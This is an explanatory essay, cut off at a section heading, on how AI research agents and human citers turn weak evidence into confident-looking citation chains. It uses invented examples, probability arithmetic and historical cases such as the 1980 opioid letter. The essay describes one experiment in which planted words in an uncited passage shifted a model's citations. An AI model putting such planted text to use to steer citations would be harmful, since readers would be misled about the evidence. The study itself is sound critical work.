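# How AI-assisted research synthesis turns weak evidence into authoritative-looking citation chains

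## What it means for a citation chain to launder weak evidence

A citation chain is a series of documents in which each cites the one before it for the same claim. The chain starts at an origin, the document that first reported the data or observation behind the claim. Such chains are ordinary. For example, almost nobody who cites the boiling point of ethanol has measured it. Readers trust each writer in the chain to pass on both the claim and a fair sense of how well supported it was. AI systems that search the web and write reports with footnotes now produce some of the documents in these chains, and their reports can end up online, where other AI systems find them.

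Take an invented example. Acme sells invoicing software. In 2023 it asks its customers whether the product has helped, and 50 of them reply.

| Document | Wording of the claim | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Acme's survey, 2023 | "34 of the 50 customers who replied think our software may have reduced their billing errors." | Nothing yet |
| A trade blog, 2023 | "In Acme's 2023 survey, 68% of companies said automation may have reduced billing errors." | The sample: 50 firms, all of them Acme's customers |
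| An AI-written report, 2025 | "According to Acme, automation reduces billing errors at 68% of companies." | The hedge ("may have") and the date |
| A consultancy's white paper, 2025 | "Research shows that automation reduces billing errors at 68% of companies." | The sponsor |
| A second AI-written report, 2026 | "Several sources confirm that automation reduces billing errors at 68% of companies." | The fact that its two sources, the blog and the white paper, share one survey |

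Each change is small, and a busy editor might let any of them through. The blogger also generalized from one product to "automation", and the first AI report presented an opinion as a result. By 2026 a reader sees an unqualified statement with two footnotes, one to a consultancy, but the evidence is still the answers of 50 customers.

Evidence laundering is a rise in a claim's apparent support as people or machines restate and cite it without adding evidence. Apparent support is how confident a sensible reader would be in the claim after reading only the latest document. It can rise because the wording grows firmer (certainty inflation), the footnotes multiply, or a more respected source repeats the claim. If the consultancy had surveyed 400 firms of its own, the extra confidence would have been justified. A laundered claim can still be true. Automation may well reduce billing errors, but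 the citation chain gives no more reason to think so in 2026 than it did in 2023.

### Fabrication, summary and disinformation

All five documents in the example exist, whereas a fabricated reference cites a work that does not. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay distinguishes fabrication from citing a real work that does not support the claim, and points out that a real work may still be worthless, such as a paper mill product. Fabrication and laundering can also occur together. Tay describes a loop in which a real paper cites a non-existent one, and a chatbot with web search finds the citing page and treats it as proof that the cited work is real.

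Honest summarising is harder to distinguish from laundering, because every summary leaves things out. "In a small survey by the vendor, most customers thought the product had helped" is shorter than Acme's sentence and omits both numbers, but it wouldn't impress readers more than the original. The distinction depends on which details the writer cuts. If the writer removes those that limited the claim and keeps those that make it striking, the claim appears better supported.

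An obvious objection to the word "laundering" is that it implies an intent to mislead. Money launderers know what they are doing, but the blogger and the consultant in the example did not. Students of propaganda already use "information laundering" for an intentional tactic, planting a story in an obscure outlet so that a better-known one will pick it up. The word fits AI systems even less well. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on AI hallucination, points out that fact-checking and similar remedies often assume an intentional communicator, which does not fit errors produced without any belief or wish to persuade.

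The objection is fair, since "laundering" suggests a culprit and there usually isn't one. But "exaggeration" or "inflation" wouldn't convey that the claim's origin disappears from view, which makes the claim hard to check later. The usage is also spreading. *The claim that traveled too far*, a marketing page for the publisher Elsevier's research tool, promises a workflow that "refuses to launder". That page is evidence only of how people use the word.

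### Four questions about a citation

Anyone checking a citation can ask four questions. Does the work exist? Does it support the claim attributed to it (fidelity)? Is it a credible kind of source for such a claim (suitability)? Does it provide its own evidence, or only repeat another source on the same list (independence)?

A citation can pass three of these and fail the last. Suppose a report on a migraine drug cites two articles for the statement that the drug halved the number of attacks. One describes a trial with 120 patients. The other is a review in a respected journal, and the only study its author discusses on that point is the same trial. Both articles exist, contain the statement, and are reasonable sources to cite about a drug. But a reader who treats them as separate evidence is counting the same 120 patients twice. To notice the overlap, someone has to check the review's own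 references.

The other checks take less investigation. A library catalogue will usually show whether a source exists, and a careful reading of the cited passage will show whether the citation represents it accurately. Whether the source is suitable depends on the claim as much as on the source. Acme's website, for example, is an excellent source for Acme's prices but a poor one for the effect of automation on billing errors.

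A primary source reports data that its authors collected. A secondary source, such as a news story, a textbook or most white papers, reports what others found. A preprint is a paper that its authors have put online before peer review, in which a journal asks other specialists to criticise a manuscript and uses their advice to decide whether to publish it. A systematic review is a secondary source whose authors state beforehand how they will search and which studies they will include, then assess every study that qualifies.

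These labels are only a rough guide to the strength of evidence. A preprint on a large trial with a published plan and open data can be much better evidence than a journal article on 20 volunteers. Journals also retract papers, and news of a retraction often doesn't reach readers. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a search for a retracted article in Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews. Elicit's summary did not mention the retraction, although the word "RETRACTED" appeared throughout the plain-text view of the article.

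*Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes AI systems that weigh evidence by where it appeared, scoring a top-tier journal above an unverified blog. Such a rule would have marked down the blog in Acme's chain, but it would do nothing about a bad paper in a good journal. That is why formal grading schemes also look at how researchers ran a study.

### How an AI tool produces a cited report

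A large language model on its own answers from patterns it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation adds software that searches for passages matching the question, places them in the model's input and asks the model to answer from them. A deep research agent repeats this many times, then writes a long report. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), such agents are converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. The process looks simple to the user, who, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, describes the outcome, can edit a proposed plan, and gets back a structured report with citations or source links.

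The agent first splits the question into smaller ones, and their wording affects what it finds. A search for how much automation reduces billing errors favours pages with a percentage on them, and Acme's percentage may be the only one available. Many systems also send out the smaller questions in parallel. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of the research system it built on its Claude models, in which a lead agent starts three to five subagents and each condenses its findings before passing them up. If one subagent returns with the blog and another with the white paper, the lead agent may receive two seemingly independent findings, with no mention of the survey behind both, before it drafts anything.

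Unsuitable sources mostly enter during retrieval, because a page can rank well in a search engine without being good evidence. Anthropic's testers noticed that early versions of its agents consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages designed to rank well, over academic PDFs and other better sources lower in the results. Anthropic wrote that adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped. Futurism reported that when OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, the company conceded that this early version struggled to tell authoritative information from rumours.

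The next step is reading, where an agent can misrepresent a source. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a minimal set-up in which a search returns only titles, addresses and snippets of text, and the agent must make a separate request to fetch a page. A snippet has room for a figure such as "68% of companies" but seldom for the sentence about who replied. Some agents rely on snippets without fetching the page. On 100 questions from BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, Yu and colleagues found an agent doing this in 20 cases when it ran on GPT-5-mini and in 17 when it ran on MiroThinker-30B, both modest models by late-2026 standards. Sometimes the agent cannot fetch the page. Of the 4,666 steps that MiroThinker took on those questions, 392 ran into a website's defences against automated reading.

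Even when an agent opens a page, the model that writes the report may never read it. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system typical of the more elaborate designs, in which reader agents extract snippets, an aggregator turns the snippets into mini-reports, and a writer agent composes the final text from the mini-reports. The writer agent, which has to choose between "may" and "does", therefore works two steps away from the source. Shi and colleagues describe a memory method, MEM1, in which the agent summarises what it has learnt after every interaction and discards the earlier text. Each time the material is condensed, a hedge or a sample size can be lost.

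Drafting poses a different risk to fidelity. If the outline calls for a paragraph on costs but the agent has found nothing about them, the model may fill the gap from memory. Yu and colleagues examined 100 reports from each of two agent frameworks. They found claims that the retrieved evidence didn't support in 25 reports from Open Deep Research, which ran on GPT-5, and in 80 from Step Deep Research, which ran on Step-3.5-Flash. The agent had overlooked a conflict between sources or relied too heavily on one of them in 10 of the Open Deep Research reports and 23 of the Step Deep Research reports. GPT-5 graded the reports, including those it had written, so the difference between the frameworks is less reliable than the finding that both have the problem.

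Last, the system attaches citations. A model that writes references from memory will sometimes invent them. Tay describes a safer method, in which the database gives every stored passage an identifier and the model writes only that identifier after its sentence. An ordinary program then checks that the search returned a passage with that identifier and replaces the identifier with the stored reference. With a closed, curated collection, this nearly eliminates fabricated references, but systems that search the open web cannot easily adopt it.

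Citing real papers does not ensure that an AI tool summarizes them accurately. McGill University published an informal test of Consensus, an AI search tool for research papers, that found no invented references. But the tool's summary graph, which is supposed to show how many papers answer yes or no to a question, often did not match the tool's text, including on whether ivermectin can treat cancer.

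A genuine passage can also be the wrong one to cite, because a model may write its sentence first and find a citation afterwards. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes a model answering from memory and then adding a source that is merely plausible. Researchers call this post-rationalisation and distinguish it from a failure of fidelity (many of them call fidelity "correctness"). *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that already knows the capital of Germany. It may cite one document that agrees with its answer and another that merely contains the word "Berlin". Only the first citation has fidelity, but the model relied on neither document.

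Some products make citation a separate job. Anthropic's research system, for example, has a dedicated citation subagent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. *Text First, Evidence Later?*, an opinion piece on a discussion forum, complains that some researchers also work backwards, generating a draft with a chatbot and then looking for references to fit it. The piece gives anecdotes but no figures on how common this is.

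Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily planted words can move a citation. They had a small model (7 billion parameters) answer questions from five passages, then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the words were planted in the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it gave the same answer but cited that summary. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims, and on a fourth set, drawn from other web pages, for 2.9%. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better.

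Khan and Bhuyan report that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based questions. They measured how often a small model cited text planted to attract a citation. Nobody plants such text in ordinary use, but a web full of pages that repeat one another's sentences creates fairly similar conditions. If larger agents have the same tendency, which Khan and Bhuyan did not test, an agent that has just written "automation reduces billing errors at 68% of companies" will tend to cite the white paper, where those words appear, rather than the survey, which covered 50 customers and used the words "may have".

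## Why repeated claims look better supported than they are

A reader who finds Acme's claim about billing errors in five documents will usually trust it more than a reader who finds it in only one. How much more trust the claim deserves can vary greatly depending on where the five documents got it.

### Counting one source five times

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief, and it is easiest to apply with odds. A reader who gives a claim a 20% chance of being true holds odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing it if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If a source would report the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, the report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the reader's odds by 3 gives 0.75, a probability of about 43%.

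If the reader then found four more studies, each as good as the first and each with its own data, each would triple the odds. Together, the five studies would multiply the odds by 243 and bring the probability to about 98%. But if the four new documents only repeat the first, the probability stays at 43%. Once the first source had reported the claim, they would have repeated it whether it was true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. A reader who mistakes the copies for separate studies will be nearly certain of a claim that is more likely false than true.

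Repetition can make even weak evidence look strong. A source with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 20% to only 27%, but counting ten copies of it as independent sources raises that confidence to 94%.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, or persuasion bias. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of theory, describes it as a kind of double-counting and attributes it to limited attention.

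### Sources that overlap in part

Many sources are neither copies nor fully separate. Two surveys may recruit from the same mailing list, and two reviews may discuss mostly the same trials. Statisticians handle such cases with an effective number of sources, the number of independent sources that would be as informative as the ones at hand. For n sources whose errors have a correlation of r with one another, it is

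n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten sources count as ten independent sources if the correlation between them, r, is 0, and as one if r is 1. If r is 0.8, they count as 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2. Adding more sources hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 in this case.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for the effective number of independent readings from the variance of an average. If n readings are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of one reading divided by n. If each pair has correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, because averaging cannot remove what the readings share. Dividing n by that factor gives the effective number.

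This derivation assumes that every source is equally noisy and that every pair is equally correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that, with unequal variances, the formula no longer describes the error of a plain average. The r in the formula is the correlation between the sources' errors, so when two good thermometers agree because both are right, their agreement is no reason to discount either. The formula also covers only scatter, not shared bias. If every vendor surveys its own satisfied customers, all the surveys will be too favourable by a similar amount, even if r is low.

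If the errors follow a bell curve and all the sources report the same figure, the joint likelihood ratio is the ratio for one source raised to the power of the effective number of sources. For ten sources, each with a ratio of 3, and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, Bayes' rule raises the reader's probability for the claim from 20% to 49%. Treating the sources as independent would raise it above 99.99%. This calculation is only a rough guide for sources that answer just yes or no.

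Nobody knows how strongly errors are correlated across a typical list of footnotes, but researchers have measured the correlation for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers on 1,000 pairs of sentences with the majority view of 100 people. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method that does not assume equal correlations gave almost the same result. On the 319 sentence pairs where all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

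Asking one model repeatedly adds even less evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were equivalent to 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings, depending on the model. Both results come from older models doing judging tasks, so the numbers may not apply to research reports. Still, the same answer from three AI tools is probably much weaker evidence than the same answer from three independent sources.

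### What a chain loses

Real restatements lose information, unlike the perfect copies assumed so far. Acme's claim, for example, lost its hedge and sample size. In a simple model, each restatement has a 90% chance of keeping the meaning, independently of the others. The chance that the meaning survives is then 81% after two restatements and about 59% (0.9⁵) after five. After seven, the meaning is more likely to be lost than kept.

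Errors compound in this way only if each writer works from the previous document alone and the claim still has qualifications to lose. Often it has none left. Once "may have reduced" has become "reduces", writers cannot drop the hedge again, and a short, flat sentence is easy to copy exactly. A claim with three qualifications might lose them all in the first four links and then be repeated unchanged for years. The error has stopped growing by then, but the claim remains overstated, and the stable wording could even reassure someone comparing the later documents.

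An altered claim is corrected only if a writer goes back to the original source. Suppose each writer who starts from a faithful version has a 10% chance of altering the claim, and each writer who starts from an altered version has a 10% chance of checking the source and restoring the meaning. As the chain grows, the chance that the latest document is faithful settles at 50%. Without correction, it would fall to 12% after 20 links. Measuring the actual rate of loss requires experiments in which models repeatedly rewrite a text.

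Accuracy also depends on whether writers read the original source themselves. If five writers all read the original survey, and each independently has a 90% chance of reporting it accurately, there is a 99% chance that at least three do. A reader who compares the five accounts can then spot one that differs from the rest. This makes the reader more certain of what the survey found, but the evidence is still the answers of the same 50 customers.

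### How careful writers can mislead one another

A group can also go wrong when every member reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person does best to follow those who went before, regardless of his or her own information. In one example, a referee learns that another journal has already rejected the manuscript. The referee cannot judge its quality perfectly, so he or she should give the earlier rejection some weight. A third referee who hears of two rejections has even more reason to reject it.

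Their basic model is easy to apply to citations. Writers decide in turn whether to repeat a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each has a private hunch that is right, say, 70% of the time, and sees what earlier writers did but not what they thought. Ann goes first and follows her hunch. Bob goes second and can infer Ann's hunch from her choice. If his hunch agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two hunches cancel out and he tosses a coin.

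Suppose Ann and Bob both repeat the claim. Carol then thinks it has a 75% chance of being true. If her own hunch is that the claim is false, the chance drops to 57%, which is still more than half, so she repeats it anyway. Dan can't tell from her choice what her hunch was, so he is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. Even if a thousand writers repeat the claim, the only evidence behind it is what Ann and Bob thought.

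With hunches of this quality, the group settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the time. Each writer alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching the others helps only a little. Pooling all the hunches would bring the error rate close to zero. A respected source early in the sequence can make things worse. If Ann's hunches are known to be slightly better than everyone else's, Bob defers to her at once, and the whole sequence rests on her opinion alone.

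In this model, people have hunches without any effort, but checking a source takes time. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if getting private information takes any effort at all, only the first person will do it. Bob has no reason to investigate, because even a contrary finding would only cancel Ann's choice and leave him undecided. He is right not to bother, but later writers are worse off because they never get the evidence he would have produced.

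Footnotes let a reader see a predecessor's evidence as well as the conclusion, but checking that evidence takes effort. In the model, the group reaches the right answer when everyone sees all the earlier evidence. The survey also covers a version in which people can ask a predecessor for reasons with a little effort. Wrong cascades return there, because people eventually do better by copying than by asking. Readers face the same kind of choice when checking a footnote means opening the source and reading 30 pages.

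Hedged wording would help as well. Cascades arise when people face an all-or-nothing choice, and they generally disappear when people can adjust their actions by degrees, because the adjustments reveal their doubts. A writer who changes "reduces" to "probably reduces" passes on a little private information, which is lost if an AI tool changes the wording back.

Readers also can't see which writers considered a claim and left it out. The survey describes a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see only how many others adopted something and don't know how many had the chance. In a large population, everyone eventually adopts it, whether or not it is any good. People who know roughly how late they come in the sequence can do better, because a small number of adopters then suggests that many others said no.

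In a rational cascade, everyone knows that the shared view rests on little evidence, so a small piece of public news can end it. That safeguard disappears under correlation neglect, when people mistake followers for independent witnesses. Each new follower then makes them more confident, and they can become certain of the wrong answer. A citation chain with hidden origins makes this error more likely, because someone reading the fifth document cannot easily tell that it follows four others.

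AI systems could take part in either process. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) argues that social influence causes a cascade only when there is also a feedback loop, in which the group's output becomes the signal its members respond to. An AI-written report can create such a loop if it appears online and other agents retrieve it, but not if it stays in someone's inbox.

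### Does a follower's agreement count for anything?

The calculations above gave no weight to a copied claim. Philosophers disagree about whether that is right, and the answer affects how much support a second footnote adds.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many others are on each side. He considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that someone hears from a second, third and fourth person who all accepted it uncritically. The number of people who agree doesn't seem to matter in either case.

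1. A hearer should weigh a speaker's belief by its likelihood ratio, that is, by how much likelier the speaker is to hold it if it is true than if it is false.
2. When a second speaker agrees with the first, the hearer should multiply by a further ratio: the chance that the second would agree with the first if the claim were true, divided by the chance of the same agreement if it were false.
3. Someone who merely reflects the first speaker is equally likely to agree in both cases, so this further ratio is 1.
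4. Therefore the reflector's agreement should not change the hearer's belief.

Even a follower who echoes the guru only 40% of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same for true claims and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. He allows that a second believer adds evidence if they reached the belief separately, such as through another experiment, or examined the first speaker's reasons and could have rejected them.

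Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, an overview of the debate, explain the objection with an example. Several sensible people believe that tomorrow will be cold only because a weather forecaster predicted it. They know nothing about meteorology, but they know the forecaster's record, so they may be good judges of forecasters. If they are, their trust is a reason to trust the forecast. On this account, Goldman's proof wrongly holds the hearer's probabilities fixed when learning of that trust should change them.

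In a 2013 paper that Barnett discusses in *Belief Dependence* (2019), Lackey distinguishes two ways of relying on someone. An autonomous follower assesses the source's reliability and watches for signs of error, so their agreement has some weight. A non-autonomous follower just repeats the source and adds nothing, but Lackey attributes this to the follower's irrationality. In either case, she argues, we don't need a principle that dependent beliefs count for nothing, at least among people with equal evidence and ability.

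Barnett argues that agreement among many perfectly rational people can be no stronger evidence than one person's opinion. In Barnett's example, a million people determine the sex of chicks by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody ever misapplies. They have never met, and none of them simply repeats what another has said. If all of them call a chick male, the chance that it is male is 90%, the same as if only one of them had said so. On Barnett's view, an opinion adds no evidence when someone who knew the other opinion could have predicted it with certainty. The example closely resembles a million people putting the same question to the same AI tool.

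Much of the dispute depends on what the hearer already knows. Coady's forecaster case can be fitted into Goldman's second premise. If the hearer is unsure whether a source is reliable, and the follower tends to choose reliable sources, then the follower is more likely to agree when the claim is true. The further ratio is therefore above 1, and the follower was never a non-discriminating reflector from the hearer's point of view. Barnett points out that if the hearer already knows the follower has vetted the source, the vetting is the evidence, and the later agreement adds nothing to it.

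Some invented numbers show how much evidence each kind of citer adds. The reader again starts out thinking the claim has a 20% chance of being true, and a source with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises that to 43%. Suppose the ratio is only 3 because the reader is unsure how reliable the source is. There is a five-in-eight chance that it is right 90% of the time, and otherwise it is right half the time. A second writer now repeats the claim.

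| What the second writer did | Factor by which the odds rise | Reader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the claim without checking anything | 1 | 43% |
| Judged the source's reliability, then copied | 1.4 | 51% |
| Read the study, and would have caught half of all false claims | 2 | 60% |
| Ran a separate study of the same quality | 3 | 69% |

In the second row, the writer accepts 80% of reliable sources and 40% of unreliable ones. In the third, the writer never rejects a true claim. So Goldman is right about the citer who did not check, and Coady and Lackey are right that a citer who chose carefully adds something. But even if a thousand writers vetted and approved this source, the reader could at most become certain that it is right 90% of the time, which would justify 69% confidence in the claim. If the reader counted just five of those writers as independent studies, that confidence would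 rise to 98%.

"Checked the source" can also mean less than the third row assumes. A writer who confirms that Acme's survey contains the figure 68% has checked only that the figure was quoted correctly. This protects the citation chain from further loss of accuracy, but it doesn't make a survey of 50 customers stronger evidence.

Readers can rarely tell from a footnote which row of the table applies. If a reader thinks that one writer in five studies the source as described in the third row and the rest copy, an extra citation multiplies the odds by about 1.1, raising the reader's estimate from 43% to 45%. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, people may assume that experts' opinions are independent and simply count them. Goldman objected that people in one field are very often influenced by the same third party, so independence is a poor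 default. It looks like an even poorer default for documents that an AI tool found with one search. An agent that relies on a search snippet without opening the page, a behavior Yu and colleagues observed, belongs in the first row.

### What would test the theory

If readers and models overlook shared origins, they should become more confident as a claim is copied more often, even when every copy names the same origin. Researchers can test this by holding the evidence fixed and varying only the number of documents, as they have done to measure how repetition affects language models.

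The chain model predicts that a document's fidelity to the original study depends on how many links separate the two, regardless of the document's age. Auditors could test this by comparing writers who cite a study directly with writers who cite it through someone else. A steady decline in fidelity with each added link would suggest that errors compound. If fidelity levelled off, they would need to check whether altered versions ever regain the original wording, which happens under correction but not under saturation.

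Rational cascades and uncritical copying should both produce many citations that lead back to a few documents with data, a pattern one can look for in a map such as Greenberg's citation network. After a public correction, a rational cascade should collapse quickly, while people who have been counting copies as separate evidence should barely change their minds. This difference can distinguish the two explanations only among writers who saw the correction, because others may repeat the claim simply because they never heard it was corrected.

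For AI tools, the hardest thing to observe is how often the next writer goes back to the original study. An audit of AI-written reports can estimate how much accuracy is lost at one step in a citation chain. To learn whether the error spreads, researchers would need to follow the same claims through later documents, some written with AI tools and some without, and record which writers opened the original study.

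## Citation errors and unfounded authority before AI

Long before language models existed, researchers misquoted one another, copied references to papers they had not read and treated reviews as new evidence. That record is the baseline for judging AI tools, because a tool that misrepresents one source in ten makes things worse only if people misrepresent fewer.

### How a claim about muscle disease gained authority

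Many specialists came to believe that beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also plays a role in the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. They thought that patients' muscle fibres produce the protein and are then injured by it, and this belief guided research and treatment trials. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) studied how papers that stated the belief supported it, but did no experiments to test whether it was true.

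Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for English-language articles that mentioned muscle disease together with beta amyloid or two related molecules. Of the 766 he found, 242 discussed whether those molecules are abnormally present in these patients' muscles. He recorded every statement on this question and the papers cited for it. He sorted the papers by whether they contained experimental data on the question, and the citations by whether they supported the claim. A colleague checked the work for 17% of the papers. The network had 675 citations, of which 636 were supportive and 21 critical.

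The data behind the claim were thin. Greenberg compared ten papers that reported data, four supporting the claim and six weakening or refuting it. The four supportive papers came from one laboratory and did not report how many fibres were affected. Two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Three of the critical papers, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. The researchers saw no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands.

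Greenberg named three distortions that had given the claim its authority. One of them, citation bias, is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten, and the six critical papers received 6%. Researchers left out the critical findings without arguing against them, and some left out their own. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones. One of the two was never cited again by the laboratory's members, although they made 104 citations about beta amyloid to other papers with data. Greenberg then simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. In that network, five of the six critical papers ranked as authorities under a method like those search engines use to rank web pages. A search tool that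 relied on the real citations would have favoured the four supportive papers.

Amplification is the growth of a claim through citations to papers that have no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, but the number of chains they formed grew 777-fold, to 220,553. If ten papers cite a review that cites four studies, 40 chains run through that review, so the total number of chains is less informative than the routes they took. About 95% of them passed through four reviews by one research group, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random.

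Invention means creating a fact through citation, which can happen in several ways. The supportive laboratory had written that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited this but stated as fact that the deposits appear before other damage. Of 37 citations on this point, nine led to papers that contained nothing about timing. In another case, three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although the researchers had found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor in three of their five patients. Within ten years, those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive citation chains.

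The distortions also appeared in grant applications. Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 proposals it had funded and received nine, apparently the most relevant ones. Eight contained citation bias or invention. Their authors cited primary data 23 times and acknowledged a critical finding in only one of those citations. In one proposal, the applicants justified their research by stating that the protein accumulates early, citing two papers that had presented this as a hypothesis or a likelihood.

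Greenberg suggested that the belief might be an information cascade. But no review mentioned the critical data, so many authors may never have heard of them. A citation map cannot show which authors knew about the data.

### The 1980 letter on opioids

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction is rare in such patients. The letter gave no information about how long patients took the drugs or what happened after they went home, so it was poor evidence about the risk of addiction for someone who takes opioids for months for back pain.

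*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) identified 608 later citations of the letter. Eleven other letters published in the same journal around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing author portrayed the 1980 letter. In 439 cases (72.2%), the author cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. In 491 cases (80.8%), the author did not mention that the patients described in the letter were in hospital.

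Neither number is an exact count of misuse. Someone could correctly cite the letter for low addiction rates in hospital, and a critic might not mention the hospital. But the two groups must overlap by at least 322 articles, so more than half of the citing articles used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare without mentioning that the patients were in hospital. Some authors went much further, including one quoted by CBS News who wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

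According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, citations more than doubled in 1996, as the opioid OxyContin reached the market. Leung and colleagues believe the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring doctors. That is plausible, but they counted citations, not prescriptions, and drug companies were also promoting opioids in other ways.

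The companies used the letter too. Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, searched an archive of documents disclosed through litigation and found 3,666 that cited the letter or any of 14 other articles. In one, Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, gave its sales staff a template for answering doctors' worries about addiction. The template misstated how long the patients in the 1980 letter had taken opioids. Organisations outside the industry then repeated similar claims. In 2014 a network of clinicians who treat homeless people recommended ruling out "pseudoaddiction", in which undertreated pain supposedly looks like addiction, before diagnosing a substance use disorder. It cited a case report on a single patient. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the network may not have known how weak this evidence was. People who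 don't intend to mislead anyone can therefore repeat a claim that a company spreads for profit.

### Claims with no data behind them

Porter and Jick had patient records, but other widely repeated claims have no data behind them, such as the story of the decimal point in spinach. Rekdal's *Shades of grey in academic citation practice* begins with a 1995 medical article by Larsson about how inadequate citation spreads false data. Larsson wrote that people think spinach is rich in iron because someone misplaced a decimal point, and cited a 1981 article by Hamblin. Hamblin gave no source, and Rekdal found no documentation that the decimal error ever happened.

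Rekdal had told the story earlier in "Academic Urban Legends". A post about that paper on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2014) adds that the names of the German scientists who supposedly caught the error change from version to version. Rekdal points out that a writer could easily add recent books and journal articles to the reference to Larsson. The list would look impressive, but every item would lead back to one sentence of Hamblin's.

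Copying is usually invisible, but shared mistakes can reveal it. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) mentions a well-known sociology book whose title appeared with the same error in 23% of the papers citing it. It also cites Simkin and Roychowdhury, who modelled the spread of misprints in physics and estimated that authors copy 70–90% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. The estimate depends on the model, and a person who copies a reference may still have read the work.

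Citation chains on Wikipedia can become circular, a process the cartoonist Randall Munroe named "citogenesis" in 2011. Someone adds an unsourced claim to an article, a journalist repeats it, and an editor then cites the journalist as the source. Walsh (2014), in *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark*, recounts the story of a 17-year-old who in 2008 invented the nickname "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon. A year later he found the nickname on hundreds of websites, and it later appeared in the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*.

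Experts can create the same loop. In 1974 the lichen specialist Vernon Ahmadjian told a seminar that lichens dominate 8% of the Earth's land. Douglas Larson, a student in the room, repeated the figure at a conference in 1986 and in print a year later, without naming Ahmadjian. In 1995 Ahmadjian, evidently unaware that the number was his own, cited Larson for it. Nobody has measured it. Larson and two co-authors later found the figure in 76 academic articles (Drotos, Larson and McMullin, 2024, *Scientific telephone*). At least 12 articles presented it as certain, 17 changed the number to values between 6% and 10%, and at least 18 replaced "dominate" with something else, such as cover or diversity. Yet 67 of the 76 cited Larson or Ahmadjian directly, so most of these authors were only a step or two from the start of the chain. If they had traced the figure back, they could have corrected their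 wording and would have found no evidence for it.

### How often citations are wrong

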